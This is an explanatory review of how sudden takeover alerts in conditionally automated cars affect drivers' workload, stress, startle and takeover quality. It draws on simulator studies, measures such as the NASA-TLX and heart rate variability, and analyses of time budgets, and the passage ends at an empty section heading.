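# How sudden alerts affect drivers' workload, stress and takeovers in automated driving

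## What does a takeover request ask of a driver, and how are workload and stress measured?

A takeover request is an alert for the driver to take back control from an automated driving system. These alerts matter most in cars with conditional automation, which drive themselves under set conditions while the driver does something else. An abrupt alert may get the driver back to driving quickly, but it may also add workload and stress just when the driver has to think clearly.

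A driver might be playing Tetris on a phone while the car holds 100 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway when a recorded voice says "take over please". An obstacle blocks the lane seven seconds ahead, which is about 194 metres at that speed. In *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2021) put 32 drivers aged 19 to 26 through nearly this situation in a simulator, but those drivers first heard "attention please".

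### The steps of a takeover

A driver who is playing a game when the alert comes first has to notice it and understand what it means. The driver then has to stop playing, turn their attention away from the game, and look up. Next, they have to work out what is in the way, how fast the gap is closing, which lane is free, and who is coming up behind, and then choose whether to brake or change lanes. They also have to put their hands on the wheel and their feet on the pedals, which they can do while still making sense of the road. The driver then steers or brakes, and afterward has to steady the car.

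Understanding the scene is the slowest part of a takeover. Human factors researchers call this understanding situation awareness, which means knowing what is around the car, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Zhang and colleagues cite a video experiment in which people needed at least 7 seconds to work out the basic layout of a traffic scene, and their estimates of speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds. They also cite a review of 25 studies which found that drivers usually take over about 3 seconds after the alert, so many drivers probably act before they fully understand the scene.

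Drivers also need time to steady the car after taking over. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed 704 takeovers in a simulated city by 58 drivers who had been playing a puzzle game on a phone. Steering settled about 8 seconds after the driver took control, and speed after 8 to 10 seconds. If those figures held on the motorway, a driver who took over 3 seconds after the alert would still be correcting the steering until about 11 seconds after it, well after the car had reached the obstacle. This comparison is rough because the study used city streets and planned handovers.

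The 7 seconds in the example are the time budget, the interval between an alert and the hazard or limit the driver must deal with. Many papers call it lead time. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) divides it into the driver's response time and the takeover buffer, which is the time left for the manoeuvre. A driver who responds after 3 of the 7 seconds has a buffer of 4 seconds.

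Studies customarily give drivers seven seconds to take over, according to Liang's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*. Liang applies the idea of a chosen time budget only to situations that the car can detect well ahead, such as roadworks or the end of the stretch where the automation works. When an obstacle suddenly enters the lane, the car can give the driver hardly any time and needs a fallback manoeuvre of its own.

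Traffic also affects how demanding a 7-second budget is. In the 2025 experiment, 57 drivers travelling at 100 km/h had 7 seconds to respond to a crash ahead, in traffic that ranged from an empty road to 20 vehicles per kilometre. In denser traffic, drivers felt more rushed and more at risk, braked harder and came closer to a collision.

### Level 3 and Level 2

The driver in the example is allowed to play Tetris because the car has conditional automation, which is Level 3 on the industry's scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). *Levels of Automation*, by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes Level 3 as "System drives, you must be available to take over upon request." At Level 2 (partial automation), the car also steers and controls its speed, but the rule is "You drive, you monitor." A handout by PAVE (2026), a public education campaign, explains that people using Level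 2 features are driving even when their feet are off the pedals.

The same beep therefore serves a different purpose in the two kinds of car. At Level 2, drivers are supposed to watch the road the whole time, so the beep is a reminder for those who have stopped, and they may have to act before it sounds. At Level 3, the beep may be the first information about the road that the driver has had in ten minutes. Findings about alerts at one level may therefore not hold at the other.

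A Level 2 driver can look at the road without paying attention to it. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work linking long periods of passive monitoring with lapses of vigilance and mind-wandering.

### Workload, acute stress and arousal

Workload is the demand a task places on a person's limited mental and physical capacity. The mental part is often called cognitive load. *Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving*, a 2026 review, defines cognitive load as the amount of information that working memory has to store and process at a given time, and lists takeover requests among the things that may add to it.

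Acute stress is a short-lived bodily and mental response to a demand that a person sees as threatening or hard to meet. Merging into heavy traffic can take an experienced driver's full attention without feeling threatening, while a passenger who can do nothing may find the same merge frightening. Startle is a narrower response, an involuntary defensive reflex to a sudden, intense stimulus.

Arousal is the broadest of these terms. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, describes it as the general level of physiological and psychological activation. A drowsy driver has too little arousal. A burst of it can temporarily offset sleepiness, but too much can lead to overreaction. Arousal isn't always unpleasant; a good run at Tetris also raises it. Most of the measures below respond to more than one of these states,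 so a single reading rarely shows how an alert affected a driver.

### Questionnaires

The most popular measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, the person rates mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration, often on scales from 0 to 100. In the original version, the person also weights the six items by how much each contributed to the workload, while the unweighted version averages the ratings.

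Suppose the Tetris driver, after safely passing the obstacle, rates mental demand at 30, physical demand at 10, temporal demand at 50, performance at 20, effort at 30 and frustration at 10. The ratings add up to 150, and dividing by six gives a score of 25.

A score of 25 means little on its own, so researchers compare scores between conditions. But averaging can hide a large change in one subscale. If a harsher alert made the driver feel far more rushed and only temporal demand changed, from 50 to 80, the overall score would rise only from 25 to 30. Researchers who report just the overall score could easily miss the added time pressure that an abrupt alert is likely to cause.

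The performance item is also easy to misread because its scale is reversed, so a low number means success. A driver who was pleased with the takeover and assumed that higher was better might enter 80 instead of 20. That mistake would raise the total from 25 to 35, twice the change from the added time pressure. Taylor (2026) concluded in *Tipping the Scales*, a dissertation on the design of these scales, that the reversal contributes to confusion and wrong answers.

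Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, reviewed its use in human-computer interaction research and found severe problems in how people apply it. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, examined the more basic problem that different measures of workload diverge.

In a simulator experiment by Azimi and colleagues, 38 drivers, 28 years old on average, took over from automated driving after doing nothing, having a conversation, or doing a memory task that required them to keep track of what they had heard two items earlier. Oddly, they rated mental demand about a third lower with the memory task than with no task, and they also rated effort and frustration lower. Azimi and colleagues suggest that waiting idly for a rare hazard is a strain, or that drivers neglected the memory task to watch the road.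 Either explanation would make the no-task condition a poor baseline for workload.

Stress ratings are simpler. In the 2025 experiment by Liang and colleagues, drivers marked on a five-point scale how far they agreed that they had been worried about an accident. Such ratings are direct and easy to collect, but like the NASA-TLX they come after the event, so a driver who avoided the hazard without trouble may remember being calmer than they were. Neither questionnaire separates the alert from the hazard that followed it, because the driver rates the whole episode.

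Researchers can also measure situation awareness by questionnaire. Zhang and colleagues used the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, whose ten questions cover the driver's understanding of the situation, the attention the driver had available, and the attention the situation demanded. The score is understanding plus available attention, minus demand. If a forceful alert makes the situation feel more demanding, the score therefore falls even when the driver has seen and understood just as much. Drivers also cannot report what they failed to notice.

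### Heart, skin and eyes

Body sensors record during the takeover, so their measurements don't rely on the driver's memory. Heart rate tends to rise under stress, but it also rises with movement, and a takeover involves grabbing the wheel and reaching for a pedal.

Heart rate variability describes how much the time between beats changes from one beat to the next. A common version, which Azimi and colleagues used, is the root mean square of successive differences:

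$$\text{RMSSD} = \sqrt{\frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_n^2}{n}}$$

Each *d* is the change, in milliseconds, from one interval between beats to the next, and *n* is the number of changes. With intervals of 800, 850 and 810 milliseconds, the changes are 50 and −40. Their squares are 2,500 and 1,600, the mean of these is 2,050, and the square root is about 45 milliseconds. The result reflects activity in the branch of the nervous system that calms the body, and researchers usually read a drop as a sign of stress or mental load.

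At 70 beats a minute, the heart beats only about eight times in seven seconds, and wristbands miss some of those beats when the arm moves. Gruden and colleagues lost many heart rate samples this way. They detected a change when they divided their recordings into five-second segments, but not when they used two-second segments.

Azimi and colleagues found no overall effect of task or hazard on heart rate variability, but their analysis left out the first and last five seconds of each interval, so it is weak evidence about brief reactions to an alert. Average variability in the reference condition was about 195 milliseconds, while healthy adults at rest usually show well under 100. A value that high suggests that errors in beat detection affected the data.

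Arousal makes the sweat glands more active, which increases the skin's conductance. Analysts separate the signal into a slowly changing background level and short peaks, then count the peaks or measure their size. Skin conductance doesn't show the type of arousal, and Gruden and colleagues note that it can reflect happiness as well as stress.

The body's response is also slow. In earlier work by the same group, the skin's response to a takeover request lasted about 20 seconds and the heart's almost 60. With a 7-second time budget, the response to the alert therefore overlaps with the response to the swerve. In the 704 takeovers, skin conductance had still not settled by the end of the measuring window, whose last segment began 12 seconds after the takeover.

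Azimi and colleagues counted fewer of these peaks with the memory task than with no task (roughly two against five), which agrees with their odd questionnaire result. But the number of peaks per minute did not differ significantly, so some of the drop might be due to periods of unequal length.

Pupil size responds faster, and pupils widen under mental load. They also respond to light, so their size can change when a driver looks up from a phone to a brighter or darker scene. In their review, Liang and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of measure, which seems the minimum for a study of alerts. A higher heart rate alone might reflect the effort of steering, but together with a higher stress rating it is reasonable evidence of stress.

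### Fast takeovers and good ones

Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the driver's first real steering or braking input. Researchers commonly count an input as real once the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10 percent of its travel. Azimi and colleagues use thresholds of 1 degree and 1 percent, so times from different laboratories are not always comparable. Touching the wheel does not count as an input, and the 2026 review excludes it partly because the time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready hardly varies between situations and seems closer to a reflex.

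Takeover quality is how safely and smoothly the driver handles the situation after taking control, and it has no single agreed measure. One measure is minimum time to collision. Time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it, and the minimum is the lowest value reached. A driver still doing 100 km/h at 50 metres from a stationary obstacle has a time to collision of 1.8 seconds. A driver can achieve a higher, seemingly safer minimum by braking violently, an objection the review repeats from earlier work.

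Maximum resulting acceleration picks up the violence. It combines acceleration along the car's path with acceleration to the side:

$$a_{\text{resulting}} = \sqrt{a_{\text{longitudinal}}^2 + a_{\text{lateral}}^2}$$

One measure of a takeover is the highest combined acceleration from braking and swerving. A driver who brakes at 4 m/s² while swerving at 3 m/s² produces a combined acceleration of √(16 + 9) = 5 m/s². Both values must come from the same instant. Larger results mean that the tyres are nearer the limit of their grip. Some researchers merge several such measures into one score.

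A faster takeover is not necessarily a better one. *Take over!* (2013), by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, describes an experiment in which BMW employees worked on a visual task in a moving simulator at 120 km/h until an alert sounded and a crash came into view in their lane. The researchers analysed data from 15 drivers who had 5 seconds to respond and 13 who had 7 seconds. Another 13 people drove the same route manually, without an alert.

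| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First braking input after the alert | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering input after the alert | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Mean acceleration, drivers taking over | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Mean acceleration, manual drivers | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

The 5-second group started braking one second sooner than the other group. But three of its 15 drivers stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder, although the middle lane was free. A stationary car on a motorway endangers the traffic behind it. Few drivers in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so even those who reacted quickly could have hit a vehicle in their blind spot.

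The evidence is weaker than the contrast suggests. The difference in acceleration between the two automated groups was not statistically significant, so the conclusion that takeover quality was poorer is based on a few drivers' mistakes and on how often drivers checked around them. Gold and colleagues' result shows that takeover time cannot be used as a measure of takeover quality. They varied the time available but used the same kind of alert throughout, so they did not test whether a harsher alert produces the same kind of haste.

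*PADA-AD Test* (2022), which describes a standard test of takeover performance, recommends situations in which the best response depends on assessing the whole scene. If braking hard is always the right response, drivers who react hastily will appear to perform well.

### What simulators leave out

Nearly all of these numbers come from simulators, because it would be unethical to send a distracted volunteer towards a real crash. Simulators also let researchers repeat the same hazard for every driver. But drivers in a simulator are in no danger, and Gruden and colleagues acknowledge that simulators may not fully reproduce the stress of real driving. In a fixed-base simulator, such as the one Zhang and colleagues used, the driver does not feel the car brake.

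Takeover times also differ between the two collections compared in the 2026 review. Across 520 cases from the research literature, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from road tests in California, the average was about 1.1 seconds. Comparing these averages does not isolate the effect of using a simulator, because people testing a prototype on a public road are hardly comparable with volunteers absorbed in a task.

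For studies of sudden alerts, the bigger problem may be that drivers expect them. In the 2025 experiment by Liang and colleagues, each driver completed nine takeovers, with each request coming 30 to 60 seconds after the automation had started. Gold and colleagues gave each driver only one request, after about 14 minutes. A driver who has already answered eight alerts expects the ninth, and may be much harder to unsettle than someone whose car has driven itself without incident for months.

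## Why might a sudden alert add to workload and stress?

A takeover request can be sudden in at least four ways. The sound may start abruptly, going from silence to full volume at once, or it may be intense, for example very loud. The request may also leave little time before the hazard or come without earlier warning. An engineer can change most of these properties separately, for example by using a quiet chime for a request that comes two seconds before a collision.

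Each property could burden the driver in a different way:

| What makes the alert sudden | How an engineer could soften it | How it might burden the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt onset | Fade the sound in | Startle |
| High intensity | Lower the volume | Startle, and a stronger impression of danger |
| Short time budget | Issue the alert earlier | Several takeover steps at once |
| No earlier warning | Prepare the driver first | Surprise, and interruption partway through a task |

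A study that changes one of these properties provides little evidence about the others. Gold and colleagues, for example, tested only the time budget. Time budget and earlier warning are harder to separate, because a driver who is warned earlier usually has longer to prepare.

### Startle and surprise

Startle is the fastest of the proposed mechanisms. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) write that the reflex makes people blink, grimace, raise their shoulders and bend their elbows, typically within 100 milliseconds. If the threat persists, a slower stress response follows, in which breathing and heartbeat speed up and the body releases the hormone cortisol.

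The startle reflex ends before a driver has looked up from a phone, but its after-effects last longer. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* cites older experiments in which startling sounds altered simple reactions for 1 to 3 seconds and information processing for 30 to 60 seconds. If those figures held for drivers, the effect on simple reactions alone would last for between a seventh and nearly half of a 7-second time budget.

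People are surprised when what happens doesn't match what they expected, so even a soft "take over please" can surprise a driver who thought the car would manage the whole trip. The driver then has to work out what has changed, which takes effort. Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals*, cite an experiment in which surprise interrupted what people were doing for almost a second in 78 percent of cases. They also note that the heart tends to speed up after a startle and slow down after a surprise. An alert that both startled and surprised a driver might therefore barely change their average heart rate.

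Car alerts probably surprise drivers more often than they startle them. Experimenters typically use sounds of 100 decibels or more to trigger the startle reflex, while ordinary speech is around 60. Surprise also seems more common than startle in aviation. *Startle And Surprise On The Flight Deck* (2014) examined pilots' voluntary incident reports and found surprise more often.

Chen and colleagues tested how much startle and surprise each interfere with thinking. Twenty-six professional pilots flew eight scenarios in a moving simulator, including an engine failure and a lightning strike. While they flew, a voice read out a number every 2.5 seconds, and they clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. After each flight they rated how startled and surprised they had been. Each extra point on the five-point startle scale was associated with answers 49 milliseconds slower.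 Surprise was not significantly linked to speed, and neither startle nor surprise was significantly linked to accuracy.

That effect is small, as going from the bottom of the startle scale to the top would add only about 0.2 seconds. The lightning strike was the most startling event, but pilots answered about as quickly after it as they did during a normal take-off. They answered most slowly after the engine failure, which they had to correct by hand. The pilots' task apparently mattered more than how startled they felt. The link with startle is also only a correlation, and pilots who struggled may have remembered being more startled.

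An earlier experiment by Duchevet and colleagues (2025) compared startle and surprise in a computer game that simulates a pilot's tasks. In later papers, Chen and colleagues cite it as agreeing with their own finding that surprise had no distinct effect on performance, but Sharma and colleagues, who include Duchevet, write that surprise mainly affected behaviour and that startle produced the stronger bodily response.

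People can even perform better after startling sounds than after ordinary ones. In *Effects of startle on cognitive performance and physiological activity* (2025), Schwartz, Deniel and Causse had 34 people do mental arithmetic while startling or ordinary sounds interrupted them. In the harder version, where participants had to compare each answer with the one from two calculations earlier, they did slightly better after the startling sounds, perhaps because moderate stress made them try harder. About two-thirds of participants visibly startled at least once. However, they heard startling sounds six times and may have got used to them. The researchers also averaged performance over the three calculations after each sound, which could hide a disturbance lasting a second or two.

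The startle reflex and its brief effects on simple reactions are well established. It is only an inference that ordinary takeover alerts trigger the reflex, or that the reflex makes drivers choose worse manoeuvres.

### The case for startling sounds

Some researchers have tried to use startle to help the driver. A loud sound can trigger a movement early if the person is already prepared to make it, like a sprinter waiting in the starting blocks. Psychologists call this the StartReact effect.

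Graci, Griffith and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of An Acoustic Startling Warning On Take-Over Reaction Time*, strapped volunteers into a seat on a sled that jolted sideways like a swerving car, and had them reach for a steering wheel. When a loud sound preceded the jolt, adults lifted their hands after 161 milliseconds, compared with 216 without the sound. The researchers did not find this effect in teenagers, or in trials where the volunteers were busy with another task.

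The same group described a larger experiment in *The effect of a startle-based warning, age, sex, and secondary task* (2023). Its 28 volunteers were evenly divided among men, women, teenage boys and teenage girls. The sound reached 105 decibels, lasted 40 milliseconds and began 250 milliseconds before the sled moved. As soon as they felt the jolt, the volunteers had to turn the wheel to line up a marker on it with another on a post. In some trials, they were typing a text message when the jolt came.

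| Action, timed from the start of the jolt | With the sound | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a hand, all volunteers | 169 ms | 194 ms |
| Touching the wheel, adults | 435 ms | 470 ms |
| Touching the wheel, all volunteers, no phone | 412 ms | 447 ms |
| Touching the wheel, all volunteers, texting | 478 ms | 482 ms |

The sound made no real difference to how soon people who were texting touched the wheel, and it didn't significantly change how long anyone took to finish turning it. Where the sound helped, it saved an average of 25 to 35 milliseconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels less than a metre. Some volunteers gained far more, up to 228 milliseconds in lifting a hand. An earlier analysis by the same group found that adults steered more accurately with the sound.

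But lifting a hand is only an early step in a takeover. A driver can let go of a phone without knowing whether to brake or which way to steer. The people on the sled didn't have to choose, because the researchers had told them what to do and there was no traffic. On a motorway, a driver can't safely prepare to swerve left before checking that the left lane is free. A loud sound that triggered a half-prepared swerve could send the car into another vehicle.

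It's also unclear whether startle produced the gain. The 2023 experiment compared a loud sound with no sound, so the sound also gave volunteers a quarter of a second's notice. A quiet beep at the same moment might have worked just as well. Marinovic and Tresilian reviewed research on the StartReact effect and found no evidence that it always depends on the startle reflex pathways.

The researchers suggest playing the startling sound after an ordinary warning has prepared the driver. That would fit their results better than using the sound alone, because it mostly helped people who were ready to act.

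### Interrupting a task partway through

A takeover request also interrupts the non-driving task. A driver who is halfway through typing a sentence has the rest of it in mind, and one playing Tetris is working out where the next piece should go. At a natural stopping point, such as just after sending the message or finishing the game, the driver has much less to remember.

Psychologists have extensively studied interruptions in office and computer work. People generally find it less disruptive to be interrupted between two parts of a task than in the middle of one. If an alert comes in the middle, the person must either abandon a train of thought or work to remember it while turning to something else.

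The interruption can also be physical. In the 2023 sled experiment, volunteers put both hands on the wheel in nearly nine out of ten trials without a phone, but in only about a third while texting. Reaching with one hand also took longer on average.

It's less certain how far the office findings apply to drivers. Studies of interruptions often measure how quickly people get back to the original task, but in a takeover the driver has to handle the interruption itself well. A driver may also drop a game quickly because avoiding a crash is obviously more important, or keep playing for a moment because the game is absorbing.

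A car can sometimes wait for a pause in what the driver is doing before it sends an alert, such as when it is approaching a planned exit, but not when a crash blocks the lane ahead.

### The time squeeze

With a short time budget, the driver has to complete the steps of a takeover faster than is comfortable. People generally experience time pressure as extra workload, and this explanation is easier to quantify than the others.

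Zhang and colleagues take their 7-second figure for grasping the layout of a traffic scene from Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*. That study showed 34 people, aged 20 to 31, animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from the middle lane at about 100 km/h. Each clip lasted 1 to 20 seconds and showed four or six other cars. Participants then placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster, or travelling at the same speed.

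People counted the cars more accurately with longer clips up to about 7 seconds and placed them more accurately up to about 12 seconds, while their judgements of speed never levelled off. They had already learned a lot before 7 seconds. For example, their sideways placement of the cars, which mainly depended on choosing the correct lane, stopped improving after 3 seconds.

The 3-second average for taking over most likely comes from Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), which combined a literature review with an experiment. Eriksson and Stanton noted that earlier research had concentrated on urgent situations. Three seconds is roughly how quickly people act when they have to hurry. In their own experiment, which involved no urgency, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, as EE World reported. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless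 cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton argued that designers should allow for this full range and not just the average.

The table below applies these figures to the Tetris driver from the previous section, who is 194 metres from an obstacle when the alert sounds. Lu and colleagues took the times for the eyes, hands and mirrors from Gold and colleagues' experiment. The figures from the video clips include an extra half-second, because the people watching the clips didn't have to look up from a game first.

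| Time after the alert | Distance to the obstacle, without braking | What typically happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 181 m | Eyes leave the game |
| 1.5 s | 153 m | Hands reach the wheel |
| 3 s | 111 m | Driver checks the mirrors and begins to steer or brake |
| 7 s | 0 m | Car would reach the obstacle |
| 7.5 s | – | Count of nearby cars levels off |
| 12.5 s | – | Placement of nearby cars levels off |
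| 20.5 s | – | Judgements of speed are still improving |

The driver would begin to steer or brake after about 2.5 seconds of looking at the road and mirrors. In that time they would need to watch the obstacle and look for a gap in the next lane, but they can't look ahead and in the mirror at once. With more time, they could do one after the other.

This comparison is rough because it combines averages from different experiments. Drivers also don't need to know about every car around them; someone moving into the left lane mainly needs to know about that lane. On the other hand, the people watching the clips had no game to put away and no car to control, so their task was easier in those respects.

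Other experiments suggest that a few seconds is not enough time. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, researchers gave drivers in a simulator 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian as accurately as people who had been driving all along.

People can still make wrong decisions when they have more time. In an experiment described in Lu's *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (2020), 32 people watched clips and chose whether to brake, steer left, steer right or leave the car to drive itself. In some clips, a car ahead slowed to a standstill in their lane. Even after watching for 9 seconds, people chose correctly in only 75 percent of these hazardous situations.

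Some cars give drivers almost no time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests with two real cars that drifted out of their lanes when their automation reached its limits. The cars issued takeover requests only about half a second before leaving the lane, roughly the time the drivers in the table took just to look up.

Gruden and colleagues cite another experiment on time budgets, in which drivers reacted fastest when they had 3 seconds, but most safely and with the least demand when they had 7.

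### The jump from low demand to high

A driver who has been sitting idle may suddenly have to deal with a busy road. Lu lists mental underload and overload among the problems that automation can cause by taking people out of the driving task. The loss of vigilance during long periods of monitoring is well established.

Young and Stanton proposed in 2002 that low demand also reduces the amount of attention a person has available. If they are right, an idle driver would have less attention available than usual just when the alert requires more. This idea is more speculative than the decline in vigilance.

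A sudden rise in demand also doesn't describe the Tetris driver's situation very well. The game already takes a lot of attention, so total demand may rise only a little when the alert comes, but the work changes from arranging blocks to judging gaps in traffic. Interruption is more relevant for this driver, while a sudden rise in demand is a more plausible explanation for someone who has been staring out of the window.

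A softer sound wouldn't prevent either problem. If the car hands over control in heavy traffic, the driver still has to deal with that traffic, however gentle the alert is. An earlier warning might help by giving the driver time to look at the road before having to steer.

### Seeing the alert as a threat

Whether an alert causes stress also depends on how the driver interprets it. Psychologists commonly explain stress by two judgements a person makes about a situation, which are how much is at stake and whether they can cope. A driver who hears a chime at the same exit every evening has little reason to worry, but the same chime may frighten a driver who is in fog or has never taken over before.

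Threat appraisal can begin very quickly. *The relation of neuroticism to physiological and behavioral stress responses* describes how the brain assesses a startling stimulus for danger, which may lead to bodily effects beyond the initial reflex. A harsh tone may also make the situation seem more dangerous, and a short time budget may make the driver doubt that they can handle it.

People who feel threatened may shift their attention towards the source of danger. A driver might stare at the obstacle and forget the mirrors. In Lu's experiment with hazardous clips, people looked less at the rear-view mirror when a car was stopping ahead, but only in clips that lasted one second. Stress could explain this, but so could a sensible decision to look at the most urgent thing first.

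In the arithmetic experiment by Schwartz and colleagues, participants who were generally more anxious did worse on the harder task after startling sounds, but not significantly worse after ordinary ones. This exploratory result came from a small sample, so it is weak evidence that anxious drivers would struggle more with a harsh alert.

Appraisal is well established in psychological explanations of stress, but its role in takeovers is mostly inferred. The crash ahead may account for the driver's fear on its own. To show that the alert adds to that fear, researchers would have to vary the sound while keeping the hazard and the time budget the same.

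## Do sudden or forceful alerts raise workload and stress in experiments?

Experiments so far provide little evidence that a more forceful sound makes drivers more stressed. A shorter time budget raises arousal slightly. Drivers report about the same workload whether they respond to a takeover request or choose to take over. None of these findings is strong, because few experiments separate the effects of the alert from those of the hazard that comes with it.

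### Forceful and mild signals

The most direct test, *Assertive Takeover Requests* (Kraut, Motnikar and colleagues, 2023), varied how forceful the sound was. Drivers in a simulator took over from an automated car and steered or braked through a series of critical situations. Some takeover requests used milder signals, and others used assertive ones, which are designed to sound urgent, for example by being louder, higher-pitched or faster. The researchers compared driving, stress and drivers' opinions, both right after the takeover and later on.

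Drivers reacted faster and braked harder after the assertive signals. The researchers found no other immediate or delayed differences and suggested that assertive signals might be the better choice.

Kraut (2022), in *Effects of User Interface Assertiveness on Acute Stress and Performance*, planned such an experiment and predicted that assertive signals would lead to faster braking and steering, but also to higher stress ratings, lower heart rate variability and poorer control of the car's sideways position. The 2023 results showed the faster reactions but not the extra stress.

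The plan drew on *Toward Minimum Startle After Take-Over Request* (2020), a preliminary study of bodily signals by Pakdamanian, Namaky and colleagues. Kraut cites it for the idea that intense warnings produce fast responses but may startle drivers and lead to dangerous braking. It is reasonable to take this hypothesis from the study, but the evidence for it is weak because the study is preliminary.

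The lack of a stress difference is stronger evidence if more drivers took part. The abstract of the 2023 paper gives neither the number of drivers nor the size of the differences. The table uses standard statistics to estimate how many drivers such an experiment would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Differences are given in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary.

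| True difference in stress | Drivers needed if each hears one kind of signal | Drivers needed if each hears both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (modest) | 350 | 90 |
| 0.5 (medium) | 128 | 34 |
| 0.8 (large) | 52 | 15 |

The right-hand column assumes that a driver's two measurements correlate at 0.5. Kraut's plan called for separate groups, so the middle column applies if the researchers followed it. Simulator experiments on takeovers often have 30 to 60 drivers. With 60 drivers split into two groups, researchers would detect a modest difference only about one time in five. A study of that size could show that a large rise in stress is unlikely, but it could easily miss a modest one.

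Kraut's measures could make a brief reaction even harder to detect. Kraut planned to use heart rate variability, which is unreliable over a few seconds, and a stress rating after each takeover.

The faster reactions may also have hidden some stress. A driver who brakes sooner has more room to avoid the hazard, which might be calming enough to cancel out the stress of an unpleasant sound. This would matter for explaining how alerts affect people, but little to a manufacturer choosing a sound, since the driver would end up no more stressed overall.

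### A tone or no tone

*The Effect of Urgency of Take-Over Requests During Highly Automated Driving* (Naujoks, Mai and Neukum, 2014) tested the effect of adding a tone to a visual request, not of making the tone more sudden or forceful. Sixteen people with extensive simulator training read magazine articles while the car drove itself through dense motorway traffic at 50 km/h. The car handed back control at places where it could no longer follow the lane markings. One group saw a flashing symbol on the centre console. The other group saw the same symbol and heard a one-second tone, and this version was labelled "urgent".

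| | Symbol only | Symbol and tone |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel, mean | 6.19 s | 2.29 s |
| Hands on the wheel, median | 2.04 s | 1.99 s |
| Hands on the wheel, 95th percentile | 20.95 s | 5.57 s |
| Largest distance from the lane centre, mean | 0.84 m | 0.43 m |

The median driver put their hands on the wheel after about two seconds, with or without the tone. The mean time was almost four seconds shorter with the tone, which mainly helped when drivers would otherwise have missed the symbol for a long time. Two drivers drifted into the neighbouring lane on a curve because they took over too late.

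Naujoks and colleagues didn't measure stress or workload. Their result is a good reason to give takeover requests a sound, but it doesn't help designers choose between a gentle sound and a harsh one. The same is true of the sled experiments by Graci and colleagues.

Urgent signals don't always speed drivers up. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Sadeghian Borojeni and colleagues in which drivers responded quickly to urgent cues on straight roads, but on curves responded more slowly to urgent cues than to non-urgent ones. Drivers must judge how far to turn the wheel on a curve, so an urgent signal may be less useful there.

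### Less time to respond

There is better evidence that a short time budget affects the body. Du, Yang and Zhou (2020), in *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving*, recruited 102 university students, with an average age of 23, for a fixed-base simulator experiment. While the car drove itself, the students did a memory task on a tablet, with a bonus for the best scores. After about 90 seconds, a voice said "Takeover", and the driver had 4 or 7 seconds to deal with an event such as a construction zone, cyclists or a swerving vehicle.

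Each student went through eight takeovers. Du and colleagues analysed 683 of the 816, excluding cases with motion sickness or equipment faults. They attached the skin sensors to the left foot and the pulse sensor to an ear lobe, so steering would have disturbed the readings less than if the students had worn wristband sensors.

Skin conductance rose after the alert and peaked about 5 seconds later. The rise was larger with the 4-second budget. This difference appeared 5 seconds after the alert and was gone by 10 seconds. While it lasted, it was 0.25 to 0.34 standard deviations, about the size of the modest effect in the first table. Du and colleagues could detect it because they had usable data from about 90 drivers, and each driver experienced both budgets.

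Drivers with the shorter budget also blinked less, mostly between 2 and 4 seconds after the alert. People tend to blink less when they have a lot to take in quickly. But the time budget had no significant effect on heart rate.

The skin response is evidence that the shorter budget raised arousal, but it is weaker evidence that it raised stress. Du and colleagues interpret the response as stress because drivers with larger responses also had more negative facial expressions, according to software that analysed video of their faces. However, the correlation was no stronger than −0.16, so differences in expression accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in skin response. The drivers rated how well they thought they had taken over, but not their stress or workload.

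Both conditions used the same voice and word, so the larger response is evidence about time pressure, not about how startling the alert was.

Traffic affected heart rate more clearly than time did. Heart rate rose by at least two beats a minute in 48 percent of takeovers with heavy oncoming traffic, compared with 38 percent when the road was clear. The difference lasted from about 12 to about 27 seconds after the alert. Drivers took over after 2.3 seconds on average, so the difference was probably a response to driving in traffic.

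The driver's activity when the alert sounds may also matter. Du and colleagues cite a 2018 simulator study by Wintersberger and colleagues, which found larger skin conductance responses when takeover requests arrived during a non-driving task than between tasks. This supports the idea that interruption adds to arousal.

### Requested and voluntary takeovers

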